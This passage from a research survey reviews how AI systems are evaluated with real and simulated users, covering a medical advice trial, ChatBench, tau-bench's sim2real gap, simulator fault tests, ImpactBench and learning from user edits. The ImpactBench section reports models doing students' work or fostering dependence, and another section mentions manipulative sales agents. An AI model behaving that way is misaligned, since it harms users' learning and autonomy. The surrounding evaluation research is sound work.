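### Whether tests without people would have predicted this

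Bean and colleagues compared their results with two cheaper kinds of test. They first tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but a model's score on the questions for a scenario was largely unrelated to how well its users did on it. In several cases the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

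They then repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patient, ten times for each scenario and model. The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, choosing the right care 57.3% of the time and listing a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulated patients were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care.

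The simulation also did not show which scenarios would give people trouble. On scenarios where simulated patients using GPT-4o did ten points better, real users did only about three points better at choosing care and no better at listing conditions. Ten scenarios are few for estimating this relationship, and the team added both comparisons after registering its plan for the trial. Still, a company relying on either test would have expected much better results than its users got.

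### How far the result reaches

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. They call their results a lower bound on performance, and say it is unclear whether better models will help users more or only widen the gap between what models can do alone and what people get from them. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how often people get bad advice in late 2026. Its account of how information gets lost may stay relevant for longer, because even a much better model can't take account of a symptom nobody has mentioned, unless it prompts the user for it.

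The participants were also only pretending to be ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. Someone with a real headache can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to keep asking than the £2.25 that participants received. But the participants had a complete written description to work from, while someone who is ill has to notice the symptoms and find words for them, possibly while in pain.

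The control group could use the whole web, so the trial compares a model with the web rather than with no help. This is the right comparison for a health service deciding whether to recommend chatbots to the public, because nearly everyone who can open a chatbot can also open a search engine. A chatbot might still be useful to someone who can't find or understand the right page on the NHS website.

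### What newer models ask before they advise

If patients leave out important information, a better model could ask for it. Two papers from August 2026 tested whether newer models do, though neither involved real patients. For the smaller one, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that open with a vague message. In one, a patient says they are throwing up and asks if it is food poisoning. It only emerges later that they have diabetes and have skipped their insulin, which could make this an emergency.

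The team ran the cases on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. Several of those replies also asked questions, but a patient who has just read advice to sip water and eat toast may not read on. Hua and colleagues call the distance between a patient's vague worry and a problem a clinician could work with the "preformulation gap".

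A short instruction to ask first reduced the nine replies to zero, but it didn't reliably get the models to ask about the fact that mattered most. In further runs, another model played the patient and revealed only what the tested model asked about. Before the script revealed the skipped insulin, diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. In a case about calf pain, the long car journey that pointed to a blood clot came up in all six conversations.

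The models had enough medical knowledge to recognize the danger once they had the facts, but they didn't ask the right question to get them. Their final advice was usually cautious. The experiment used four cases and ran each one once per model and condition, so it can't show how common the problem is.

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a much larger set of 500 cases built from existing medical conversations and questions. Each case reveals its information in up to three steps. At each step, the model should ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or send the patient for urgent care.

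When the right response was to ask, the models did so only 19.0% of the time, or 33.5% with a short added instruction. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment straight away, which is much less dangerous than missing an emergency. They recognized about three quarters of the urgent cases.

The test's design may account for some of these errors. The added instruction told the models to be "action-oriented", which could have discouraged them from asking questions. GPT-5.5 sorted every reply into one of the four categories, even replies that mixed questions with advice. Two human reviewers checked 120 of its decisions, and one agreed with 95% and the other with 85%. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) raises the same concern about tests of triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care).

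Together, the two papers suggest that information still gets lost between patients and newer models. Only another trial with people could show whether better questions would lead real patients to better decisions.

### ChatBench

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used multiple-choice questions with one right answer, which are simpler to answer and mark than requests for medical advice. The 396 questions came from MMLU, the benchmark behind HALIE's 30-question quiz, and covered maths at three levels, physics and moral judgement. Paid online workers had 7,336 conversations about them with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. In the main study, 650 people each answered three questions alone and nine with a model, and earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. Some had to try each question by themselves before opening the chat, while the others could use the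 chatbot straight away.

On its own, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. Its lead shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 points when they had tried the question first. Chang and colleagues found two reasons for the smaller lead. People often asked vaguer questions than the benchmark did, which hurt both models. They also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more of those. A company deciding between a large, expensive model and a small, cheap one might choose differently if the difference were 5 points rather than 25.

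In maths, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, the same pattern as in the meta-analyses. People who tried the question first corrected 54% of their wrong answers after chatting with a model, and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

Part of the gap between the benchmark scores and the users' scores came from the format of the benchmark's questions. Many leaderboards require the model to reply with a single letter, and scores from that method differed from the users' scores by 21 points on average. When the team let the models answer freely, which takes little extra effort, the difference fell to 10 points.

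The free-form scores were still poor predictors of how people using the model did on individual questions, with a correlation of about 0.45 between the model's accuracy on a question and theirs. If the underlying accuracies had been the same, random variation would have lowered the correlation only to between 0.88 and 0.94.

To find out where the errors came from, the team looked at questions that a model always got right alone but that people using it got wrong. In more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the correct answer only 36% of the time. Most of the errors therefore arose before the model answered, usually because the user had asked a different question or left out a number. A separate copy of GPT-4o classified these conversations, so the percentage depends on how accurately it read them. In the medical trial, at least as much went wrong after the model answered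 as before. This may be because it is easier to recognize the right answer to a quiz question than to choose between several possible illnesses.

Chang and colleagues also used the conversations to train a simulated user. Before training, it made too few human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. After training, its accuracy on new questions correlated with that of real users at 0.63 to 0.65, an improvement of more than 20 points. That correlation is still too low for the simulator to replace real users.

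### Coding tasks that need both

A person can easily make the results worse on questions that a model can already answer alone. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) set out to build coding tasks where the person is needed. They took basic programming problems and added complications that developers meet at work, such as vague requirements, diagrams, old code with little documentation, and business rules. They also added enough repetitive work to make the tasks slow to do by hand, and set a 60-minute limit.

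Forty-five computer science students and recent graduates each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They solved 18.89% of the tasks alone and 31.11% with Copilot. Copilot by itself, running Claude Sonnet 4, solved 0.67%. On the hardest tasks, participants solved 6.7% alone and 23.3% with Copilot. About half of them said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI had proposed.

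Much of the apparent synergy comes from how the tasks were selected. Luo and colleagues kept a task only if a standard model solved at most 5% of its test versions and none of the other leading models solved more than 10%. The AI's score on its own was therefore bound to be close to zero, and any improvement on the person alone would count as synergy. The solid finding is the rise from 18.89% to 31.11%, about 11 more tasks out of 90.

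The team notes that whether a task needs a person depends on the model. They tested the models available in July 2025, and newer ones may be able to do some of the tasks alone. Repeating the test regularly could show how quickly the work that still needs a person is shrinking.

### The people in GIM

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta with 820 problems that call for several kinds of reasoning but little specialist knowledge. In one problem, a historian shows the model a letter dated 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead has a ZIP code, and ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened.

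Unlike most human baselines, GIM's let people use any tools they liked, including language models. The team gave each of 246 people 20 problems and five hours, then scored people and models on a single ability scale that accounts for each problem's difficulty. The 195 people in the final analysis scored 0.13 on average, near the middle of a table that spans about three points. The best model scored about 1.63, and the 15 best people scored 1.73.

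The 15 people in the top group were selected by their scores on these same problems. Each answered only about 15 problems in the final data, so some of them were probably lucky. Their lead is therefore not enough to conclude that a skilled person with AI still beats the best AI. Testing them on new problems would show how much of the lead was skill.

Patel and colleagues call this part of the work a pilot. They say 15 minutes per problem was too short for most people to consult a model, check its answer and edit it. They also can't tell whether the people who did best supplied reasoning that the models lacked, or were just good at picking the best of several answers. Nobody did the problems without AI, so the pilot couldn't measure how much the models helped.

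### What short experiments with paid participants leave out

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the task, and the result did not affect anyone's life afterward. The health studies reviewed in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* have a similar weakness, because the evidence on checking symptoms rests largely on what people say they intend to do rather than on whether they saw a doctor.

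The medical trial and ChatBench also required people to send the model at least one message. Outside an experiment, people decide for themselves when to use a model. Someone who recognizes a cold won't ask about it, and someone who knows a chatbot is bad at arithmetic may use a calculator. The two studies therefore measure the effect of requiring people to use a model, which could be smaller or larger than the effect of having one available.

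In *AutoAnalysis*, people from online work platforms tended to gain less from AI than other participants. If this is because they put in less effort or know less about the task, then experiments like ChatBench understate what other people would gain. But people from these platforms also tend to do different tasks from the doctors and students in other experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues can't tell whether the people or the tasks explain the difference.

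The experiments are also short, a concern that Stanford CRFM raised earlier. Participants in the medical trial used the model for only one or two scenarios. With months of practice, they might have benefited more from it or stopped checking its answers. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly. A single average over all sessions would not be enough, because a group that starts badly and improves can have the same average as one that starts well and becomes careless.

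## Tests with simulated users

A company that changes its AI customer service agent every week can't recruit hundreds of people each time to find out whether the change helped. Many evaluators therefore use a *user simulator*, a second language model that plays the customer. It costs cents per conversation and can repeat the same request fifty times. Developers also train assistants with these simulators, so a simulator's quirks can affect how the assistant behaves as well as how it scores.

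These tests depend on simulated users being enough like real ones. The *simulation gap* is the difference between a system's results with simulated users and with real ones. In the medical advice trial, simulated patients chose the right care far more often than real participants did. Researchers had hardly measured this gap for agents that use tools before 2026.

### How tau-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents for an online shop and an airline. In one task, the simulated user follows an instruction that the agent never sees, and plays Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and "very brief". Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save.

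The agent has the shop's rules and 15 tools for tasks such as looking up an order or issuing a return. The two models exchange messages, and between messages the agent can use its tools, which the simulated user can't see. Because the shop allows only one return or exchange per order, the agent should calculate and report both savings, then process the return. The conversation ends when the simulated user sends a stop signal.

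A program then grades the agent, so nobody has to read the conversation or judge its wording. The agent passes if the shop's database contains exactly the right changes, in this case one return of the water bottle with the refund going to the right credit card, and if the agent's messages included the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

This check requires every task to have only one correct ending. The team ran each conversation, read it and rewrote the instruction until they found no more ambiguities. This makes the scoring dependable, but every simulated customer therefore starts with a complete and consistent idea of what they want.

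Simulated users make it cheap to repeat a task and measure how reliably an agent completes it. In the 2024 tests, each conversation cost about 61 cents, including 23 cents for the simulated user. GPT-4o, the best model tested, completed 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its chance of completing the same task in all of eight attempts was below 25%.

The format has spread quickly. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, tau2-bench, with 114 telecom support tasks in which the user also has tools, such as when a technician asks a customer to try something on their own phone. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional customers and compares its test with eleven others for conversational agents, seven of them from 2025 or 2026.

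### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced tau-bench's simulated customers with 451 online participants in the US. The participants played the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and the agent ran on GPT-5.2. The team then repeated the tasks with the same agent and 31 different models playing the customer.

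In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences and apologized for not having the order number. The human took eight turns to finish, compared with three for GPT-4o.

The team sorted these differences into four dimensions. Communication style includes politeness and message length. Information pattern is how much users reveal and how early. Clarification covers their questions and expressions of doubt, and error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach. A program measured most of these behaviors by searching the users' messages for specific words and patterns.

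To compare a simulator with people on one measure, the team used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

where *M* is the simulator's value and *H* is the value for people. Suppose people ask for clarification in 20% of their turns and a simulator does so in 5%. The similarity is 100 × 2 × 5 / 25 = 40. A simulator that asked in 80% of its turns would also get 40, so the formula penalizes too much of a behaviour as well as too little. In the actual data, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which works out at a similarity of about 7.

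The formula can give a rare behaviour a low similarity score even when the absolute difference is small. In a smaller comparison on 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of turns and a simulator never did, which gives a similarity of 0.

The fifth ingredient is the calibration error, which compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real users. The team divided the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated

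calibration error = Σ (share of tasks in the group) × |success with simulator − success with people|

Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the agent completes 90% of them with a simulator and 80% with people. The other half are hard, and it completes 40% with the simulator and 60% with people. The overall success rates, 65% and 70%, differ by only 5 points because the errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel out. The calibration error averages the absolute gaps within each difficulty group, which prevents this cancelling and gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

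Finally, people filled in a survey after each conversation, and models rated the same conversations. The rating score is 100 minus the average gap between the human and model ratings, measured as a percentage of the scale. The User-Sim Index is the unweighted average of all six scores, with the calibration error entered as 100 × (1 − error).

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
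| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.9 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 46.6 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 44.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.096 | 0.139 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 59.2 |

The people's score of 92.7 comes from comparing groups of participants with one another. It is below 100 because people also differ from each other, so it is the realistic target for simulators. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, but it still had a large gap in communication style that the average doesn't show.

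### Inflated success and inflated ratings

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one, so a company that tested only with that simulator would overstate its agent's success rate by about 14 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which simulated users volunteer what the agent needs and stay cooperative when it makes mistakes.

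However, some of the gap may come from the role-play. The participants were reading about somebody else's shopping and could overlook a line of the instructions, while a real customer is unlikely to forget which item they want to return. But real customers don't have a page of instructions setting out what they want, which could make them harder to help than the participants were.

GPT-5.1 also rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

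People also disagreed with the database check. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations the check had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. The team concludes that the check doesn't measure much of what users care about. But a customer can't see the database, and may leave happy after the agent has returned the wrong item. HALIE's crossword players made a similar mistake when they rated a misleading assistant as helpful. A company therefore needs both user ratings and the database check.

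Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can improve one habit but make others worse. The team instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, and push back or show frustration after errors, then tested it on 50 tasks. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the share of turns containing a long dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with under 2% for people. The User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, though better instructions might still work.

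### Differences between groups of users

A simulator usually represents a generic user, though real users differ. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of tau-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

The largest differences were within the United States. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, but only 22 of the AAVE speakers were in that age group. The overall difference remained after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent took the right kind of action but got the details wrong in 39% of conversations with the AAVE speakers, compared with 25% with the SAE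 speakers. Differences between countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

A company that tested this agent only with a simulator would get a single success rate and miss the 11-point gap between the two groups of customers. The simulator also matched the first group better, with a calibration error of 11.7 points, compared with 20.3 for the second.

The size of those errors is less certain than the gap between the groups of people. The team chose tasks by running each one five times with a simulated user, then used the success rates from those runs as the simulator's results. When the agent failed a task all five times, it had probably been a little unlucky, and would tend to do better on another attempt with any user, simulated or human. On the hardest tasks, the agent scored 0% with the simulator and 30.8% with people in the US, but some of that difference may come from how the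 team chose the tasks. The comparison between groups of people doesn't have this problem.

The agent's score also depended on which model played the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two companies testing the same agent could therefore publish scores about nine points apart just because they chose different models to play the user.

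Simulated users also change what developers learn from a failure. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users but only 24% of those with people, where the user was usually the cause. A developer who saw only the simulated conversations would work on the agent's mistakes and miss the cases where the agent needed to catch the user's mistakes.

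### Why a better assistant may be a worse user

Developers train assistants to give complete, well-organized answers and to go along with what the other party wants, whereas users write fragments, leave things out and insist on their own goal. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how well assistants could play the user. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the other model said it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer 61% of the time, compared with 20% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

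The team then trained a model, UserLM-8b, to produce the user's side of a conversation. They used about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o write a short summary of what the user wanted in each. The model learned to predict each user message from the summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to predict when the user would end the conversation, which the prompted assistants almost never got right.

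UserLM-8b stayed in the user's role far more reliably, offering an answer in only 6% of the multiple-choice tests. Its messages also scored as more human on a program that detects AI-written text. GPT-4o solved 57.4% of maths and coding problems when UserLM-8b played the user, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did.

Naous and colleagues take the lower figure as a more realistic estimate. But UserLM-8b also added its own requirements far more often than the other simulators, such as telling the assistant not to use a standard function. This makes the task harder, so the lower figure could be too low. Nobody tested this by having real people work on the same problems with GPT-4o.

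Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested UserLM-8b on tau-bench, where it scored only 62.0 on their User-Sim Index. It included more names and order numbers than people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The researchers suggest that it struggled to follow tau-bench's detailed instructions. It learned from people pursuing their own goals, so it may be poorly suited to playing an assigned customer such as Mei Davis.

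Among ordinary assistants, they found that a model's general ability poorly predicted how well it simulated users, except within the GPT series. Claude Opus 4 scored lower than Claude 3 Haiku, a much smaller and older model. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, found something similar without asking models to play a user. They had each model answer a question and then write the user's next message. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school maths rose from 42% for the smallest model to 97% for the largest, but the rate of realistic replies stayed close to zero when the models always chose the most likely next word. Many just repeated the original question. With more randomness, the rate reached 22% for one mid-sized model. But people often don't reply after getting the right answer, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model would play a user badly when told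 to.

Developers sometimes want a simulator that differs from the average person. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one to bargain, resist tricks such as false urgency, and reason before it replies. This could help test a sales agent against a tough customer. But real customers do fall for false urgency, so a simulator that never does would hide the harm a manipulative agent could cause.

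### Ten deliberate faults

Researchers can now grade a user simulator in several ways, which can give conflicting results. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the model-ranking company Arena and UCLA, tested these grading methods by deliberately breaking a simulator.

The team began with records of real people working with agents on projects such as web apps, games and designs. From each record, a model extracted a profile of the user, including their goal, requirements and manner. A simulator with that profile then worked with a new agent, starting from the same opening request. The team ran each session once normally and once with a deliberate fault. If a grading method works, it should give the faulty version a lower score.

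The test covered ten faults in simulated users. Some users favoured one agent, carried over their annoyance with the original agent, approved broken work, stopped too early or gave all their requirements at the start. Others pursued a different goal, dropped their requirements, wrote in a different style, switched language or helped to fix the agent's code. The team counted a fault as detected if any score in a set of measures fell reliably.

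Among the sets of measures from earlier studies, those from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six faults, and the one from VISTA detected five. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. The index was built for customer service and compares averages over many conversations, so it was unlikely to detect one user pursuing the wrong goal in a design project. None of the four detected favouritism towards one agent, which is a serious omission if the purpose is to compare agents.

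When simulated users approved broken work in every session, even the least affected VISTA measure scored those sessions above sound ones about 99% of the time. A developer who used that score to choose training conversations would have kept the flawed ones.

The team's own measures detected all ten. They assess a simulator at three levels: whether it ranks agents in the same order as real users, whether its behaviour matches that of real users overall, and whether each simulated user keeps the goals, requirements and manner of the person it represents. The third level can reveal faults that averages hide. In one session, a real user wanted to start a YouTube channel about alternate history. The simulated user chose internet mysteries instead, then asked for a logo to match. Two of the earlier measures gave this the highest possible score.

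The team has an interest in this result, since it chose the faults, designed the winning measures and decided what counted as detection. The threshold for detection was also low. The team's measures were counted as detecting early stopping because one of them scored the sound version above the faulty one in 56% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. Their scores for overall behaviour improved when sessions stopped early, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real users did. SWE-Together's measures detected early stopping much more clearly. When the team set its best measure of individual users strictly enough to accept only 5% of faulty sessions, the measure also rejected 90% of the sound ones.

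They then graded six simulators, three of them their own, on 351 real sessions in 23 languages.

| Simulator | Ranking agents | Overall behaviour | Individual users | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Arena's, with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Arena's, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| tau2-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
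| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator came first at all three levels. The first column matters most for choosing between agents, and SimulatorArena beat all three of Arena's own simulators there. Its correlation of 0.67 with the reference ranking corresponds to ordering about 30 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents correctly. The most realistic simulator overall, Arena's with Sonnet 5, ordered about 26 correctly. Both figures may be too high, because the same model judged the reactions of the real and the simulated users and could have made the same mistakes in both rankings.

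Tests with simulated users can rank agents wrongly. In one pair of conversations, a simulated user asked two agents for a logo and banner. One agent delivered image files and the other delivered only text prompts to paste into an image generator, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

### Simulated conversations as a test of effects on people

Some evaluators want to use simulated users to find out whether a model is good for the people who use it, which is a much harder question. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) lists 809 behaviours that might help or harm users, such as encouraging them to reason for themselves or making them dependent on the model. The team created six scenarios for each behaviour, three with a teenager and three with an adult, and ran them on ten models to produce 48,540 conversations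 of up to six turns.

Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and was instructed to provoke a failure. In one scenario, a learner choosing between a design course and a programming course pushes the model being tested to decide for them, and may mention that the enrolment deadline is close. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether the tested model still invited the learner to weigh the options.

The models showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, avoiding harmful behaviours, such as doing a student's work, only 16.3% of the time. In a sample of conversations, the majority of outside experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases.

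These checks support the finding that the models behaved as described in the simulated conversations, but they don't show how that behavior affects people, because no real users took part. For example, a student who gets a finished data analysis may learn a lot by studying it, or may learn nothing. The percentages also don't estimate how often the models behave this way in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to make them fail. Sonnet 5 and Luna, which helped run the test, were also among the ten models tested.

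To validate ImpactBench as a measure of impact, researchers would first need to check how often the same behaviours occur in real conversations. They would then need to assign people at random to versions of a model that differ in one behaviour, such as whether it finishes a student's work or asks them to try first. After weeks of use, people would take a test without the model's help, to see whether the groups had learned different amounts. Comparing the ten existing models would give much weaker evidence, because they differ in many ways at once. Each important behaviour would need its own study, since a score that predicts learning may not predict loneliness. Until these studies are done, ImpactBench is best treated as a list of behaviours worth testing with people, and its learning results are a good place to start.

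### What simulators are good for today

The safest use of simulated users is to find faults. If an agent refunds the wrong item for a polite simulated customer who explained everything clearly, it needs fixing, even though real customers write differently. Passing the same test is much weaker evidence that the agent works, because a real customer may explain less. Naous and colleagues recommend using simulation to find flaws that affect many users, and working with real people to learn about experts and particular groups.

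Simulators also make tests easy to repeat. Developers can use them to check whether an agent gives the same result eight times in a row, or whether this week's version fails tasks that last week's completed. The simulator and its instructions have to stay the same for these comparisons, and running several different simulators helps to show whether an improvement depends on one of them. Simulators can also play users in danger, such as someone describing suicidal thoughts, when it would be wrong to expose a volunteer to an untested reply. These tests show what the model writes, but not whether its reply would help a real person.

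Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using both simulated users and real people to choose between agents. A company can compare many agents with simulators, then run a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area with people and report whether the ranking holds. To learn how an agent treats different groups of customers, the company also has to recruit people from those groups. If the two rankings disagree, the company should use the one from people.

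## Records of how people edit a model's output

Real users can provide evidence even more cheaply than simulated users, because software can record the edits they make in their ordinary work. When the illustrator fixes an email before sending it, the software can store both the *draft*, which the model wrote, and the *post-edit text*, which is the illustrator's revised version. Nobody has to recruit the illustrator, who already has a good reason to get the email right. Comparing the two texts also shows what the illustrator wanted instead, which a thumbs-down doesn't. Developers would therefore like to use edits to both measure and train models, but an edit doesn't show why the person made it.

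### CoAuthor's keystrokes

Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) published *CoAuthor*, a detailed record of how 63 paid online workers wrote 830 short stories and 615 essays in a text editor connected to GPT-3. When a writer pressed the tab key, the editor showed five possible continuations, which the writer could accept, change or ignore.

CoAuthor's editor logged every action with its time and a copy of the text at that moment, so anyone can replay a session. Suppose a writer asks for suggestions, moves down to the third, accepts it, deletes its last four words and keeps typing. The log records each of these steps, while comparing two saved versions would show only that the text had grown.

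How much writers seem to rely on a model can depend a lot on the measure. In the same sessions, writers accepted suggestions 72.3% of the time but typed 72.6% of the final text themselves. The instructions told them to collaborate with the system, which probably raised the acceptance rate.

Counting the model's words can also understate its influence. In one story, a shapeshifter keeps dating the same woman in different bodies. GPT-3 suggested a sentence that introduced her asthma specialist, Dr. John, and the writer built the plot around replacing him. Across all the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, and writers reused about a fifth of those names later. A writer can also get an idea from a suggestion they dismiss, and a count of accepted words would not include that influence.

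Use of the model varied more by writer than by topic. Lee and colleagues scored how evenly the writer and GPT-3 shared turns, from 0 if only one of them wrote to 1 if both took the same number of turns. One writer averaged about 0.45 and another less than 0.1. A low score may therefore reflect a writer's preference for writing alone rather than poor suggestions from the model.

### The same distance for different reasons

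*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's draft into the edited text. Researchers count it in characters, words or the word fragments that models use, and often divide it by the draft's length. *Acceptance rate* is the share of suggestions that people accept, and *retained text* is the part of an accepted suggestion that is still there later.

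These measures count text, whereas *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) counts intentions. It defines an *atomic edit* as the smallest change that comes from a single intention. Changing "he" to "she" in six places is one atomic edit, while rewriting a sentence to fix a date and soften the tone is two.

Suppose the illustrator attaches the invoice, and the model writes: "Hello Sam, invoice 214 was due in July. I look forward to receiving payment soon." The illustrator could change one word in any of these ways, each with an edit distance of one.

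| Change | Reason | What a developer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| "July" to "June" | The attached invoice says June | The model misread the invoice |
| "Hello" to "Hi" | The illustrator likes a casual tone | This user may want less formal emails |
| "soon" to "Friday" | Sam promised this by phone | The model lacked a fact that only the user had |

Changing "soon" to "Friday" is an *ungrounded edit* because it adds information the model could not have known. Training a model on this edit would teach it to make up payment dates.

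An edit distance of zero is just as ambiguous. If the illustrator sends the email with "July" still in it, they may be satisfied, be in a hurry, or trust the model to have copied the date correctly. If they give up on the draft and phone Sam, there may be no edited text to compare with the draft. Users may even make fewer edits to worse text. In HALIE, they changed TextDavinci's summaries the least, though outside judges had found far fewer of them consistent with the source than TextBabbage's.

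Edit distance is also a poor measure of effort. Changing "July" to "June" takes a second, but the illustrator has to open the invoice to notice the mistake. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, which commonly measured edit distance. In real-world pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft they used. Many felt the drafts reduced their workload, but the measured time savings were inconsistent.

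The size of an edit also depends on the editor. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that 13.5% of editors changed AI-drafted medical notes far more than the rest, probably because they restructured whole drafts. A clinic with several such editors would record larger edits to the same model's drafts.

### Guessing the user's preferences

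Early work on learning from edits avoided much of the ambiguity about why people make edits by assuming that every edit had the same kind of cause. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) assumed that all of a user's edits come from hidden preferences, such as for bullet points in their notes or a casual tone with friends.

The CIPHER method uses a language model to describe a preference that would explain each substantial edit, and stores the description with the document. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. The underlying model stays the same, and the user can read and correct the descriptions.

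In a test of CIPHER, GPT-4 played a user whose preferences varied with the type of document. For example, the user wanted news summaries written for young children and Wikipedia summaries in bullet points. Across 200 documents, CIPHER cut the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. An assistant that knew the true preferences would have cut it by 86% and 94%. When an assistant learned a single preference for all types of document, its summaries needed more editing than those of the assistant that learned nothing.

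CIPHER could reduce editing without correctly identifying the user's preference. The version whose emails needed the fewest edits inferred a preference closest to the right one only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A drop in edit distance is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has correctly inferred its user's preference.

Three people also edited a small mixed set of summaries. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unedited, and 77% of those by the assistant that knew the preferences. But Gao and colleagues had told the editors which preferences to apply, so this doesn't show whether CIPHER could learn people's own preferences.

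CIPHER suits edits such as changing "Hello" to "Hi". But if the illustrator changed "soon" to "Friday", CIPHER would still try to infer a preference from the edit. It might infer that the illustrator likes specific deadlines, and the next email could then contain an invented deadline.

### A target, a comparison or a cost

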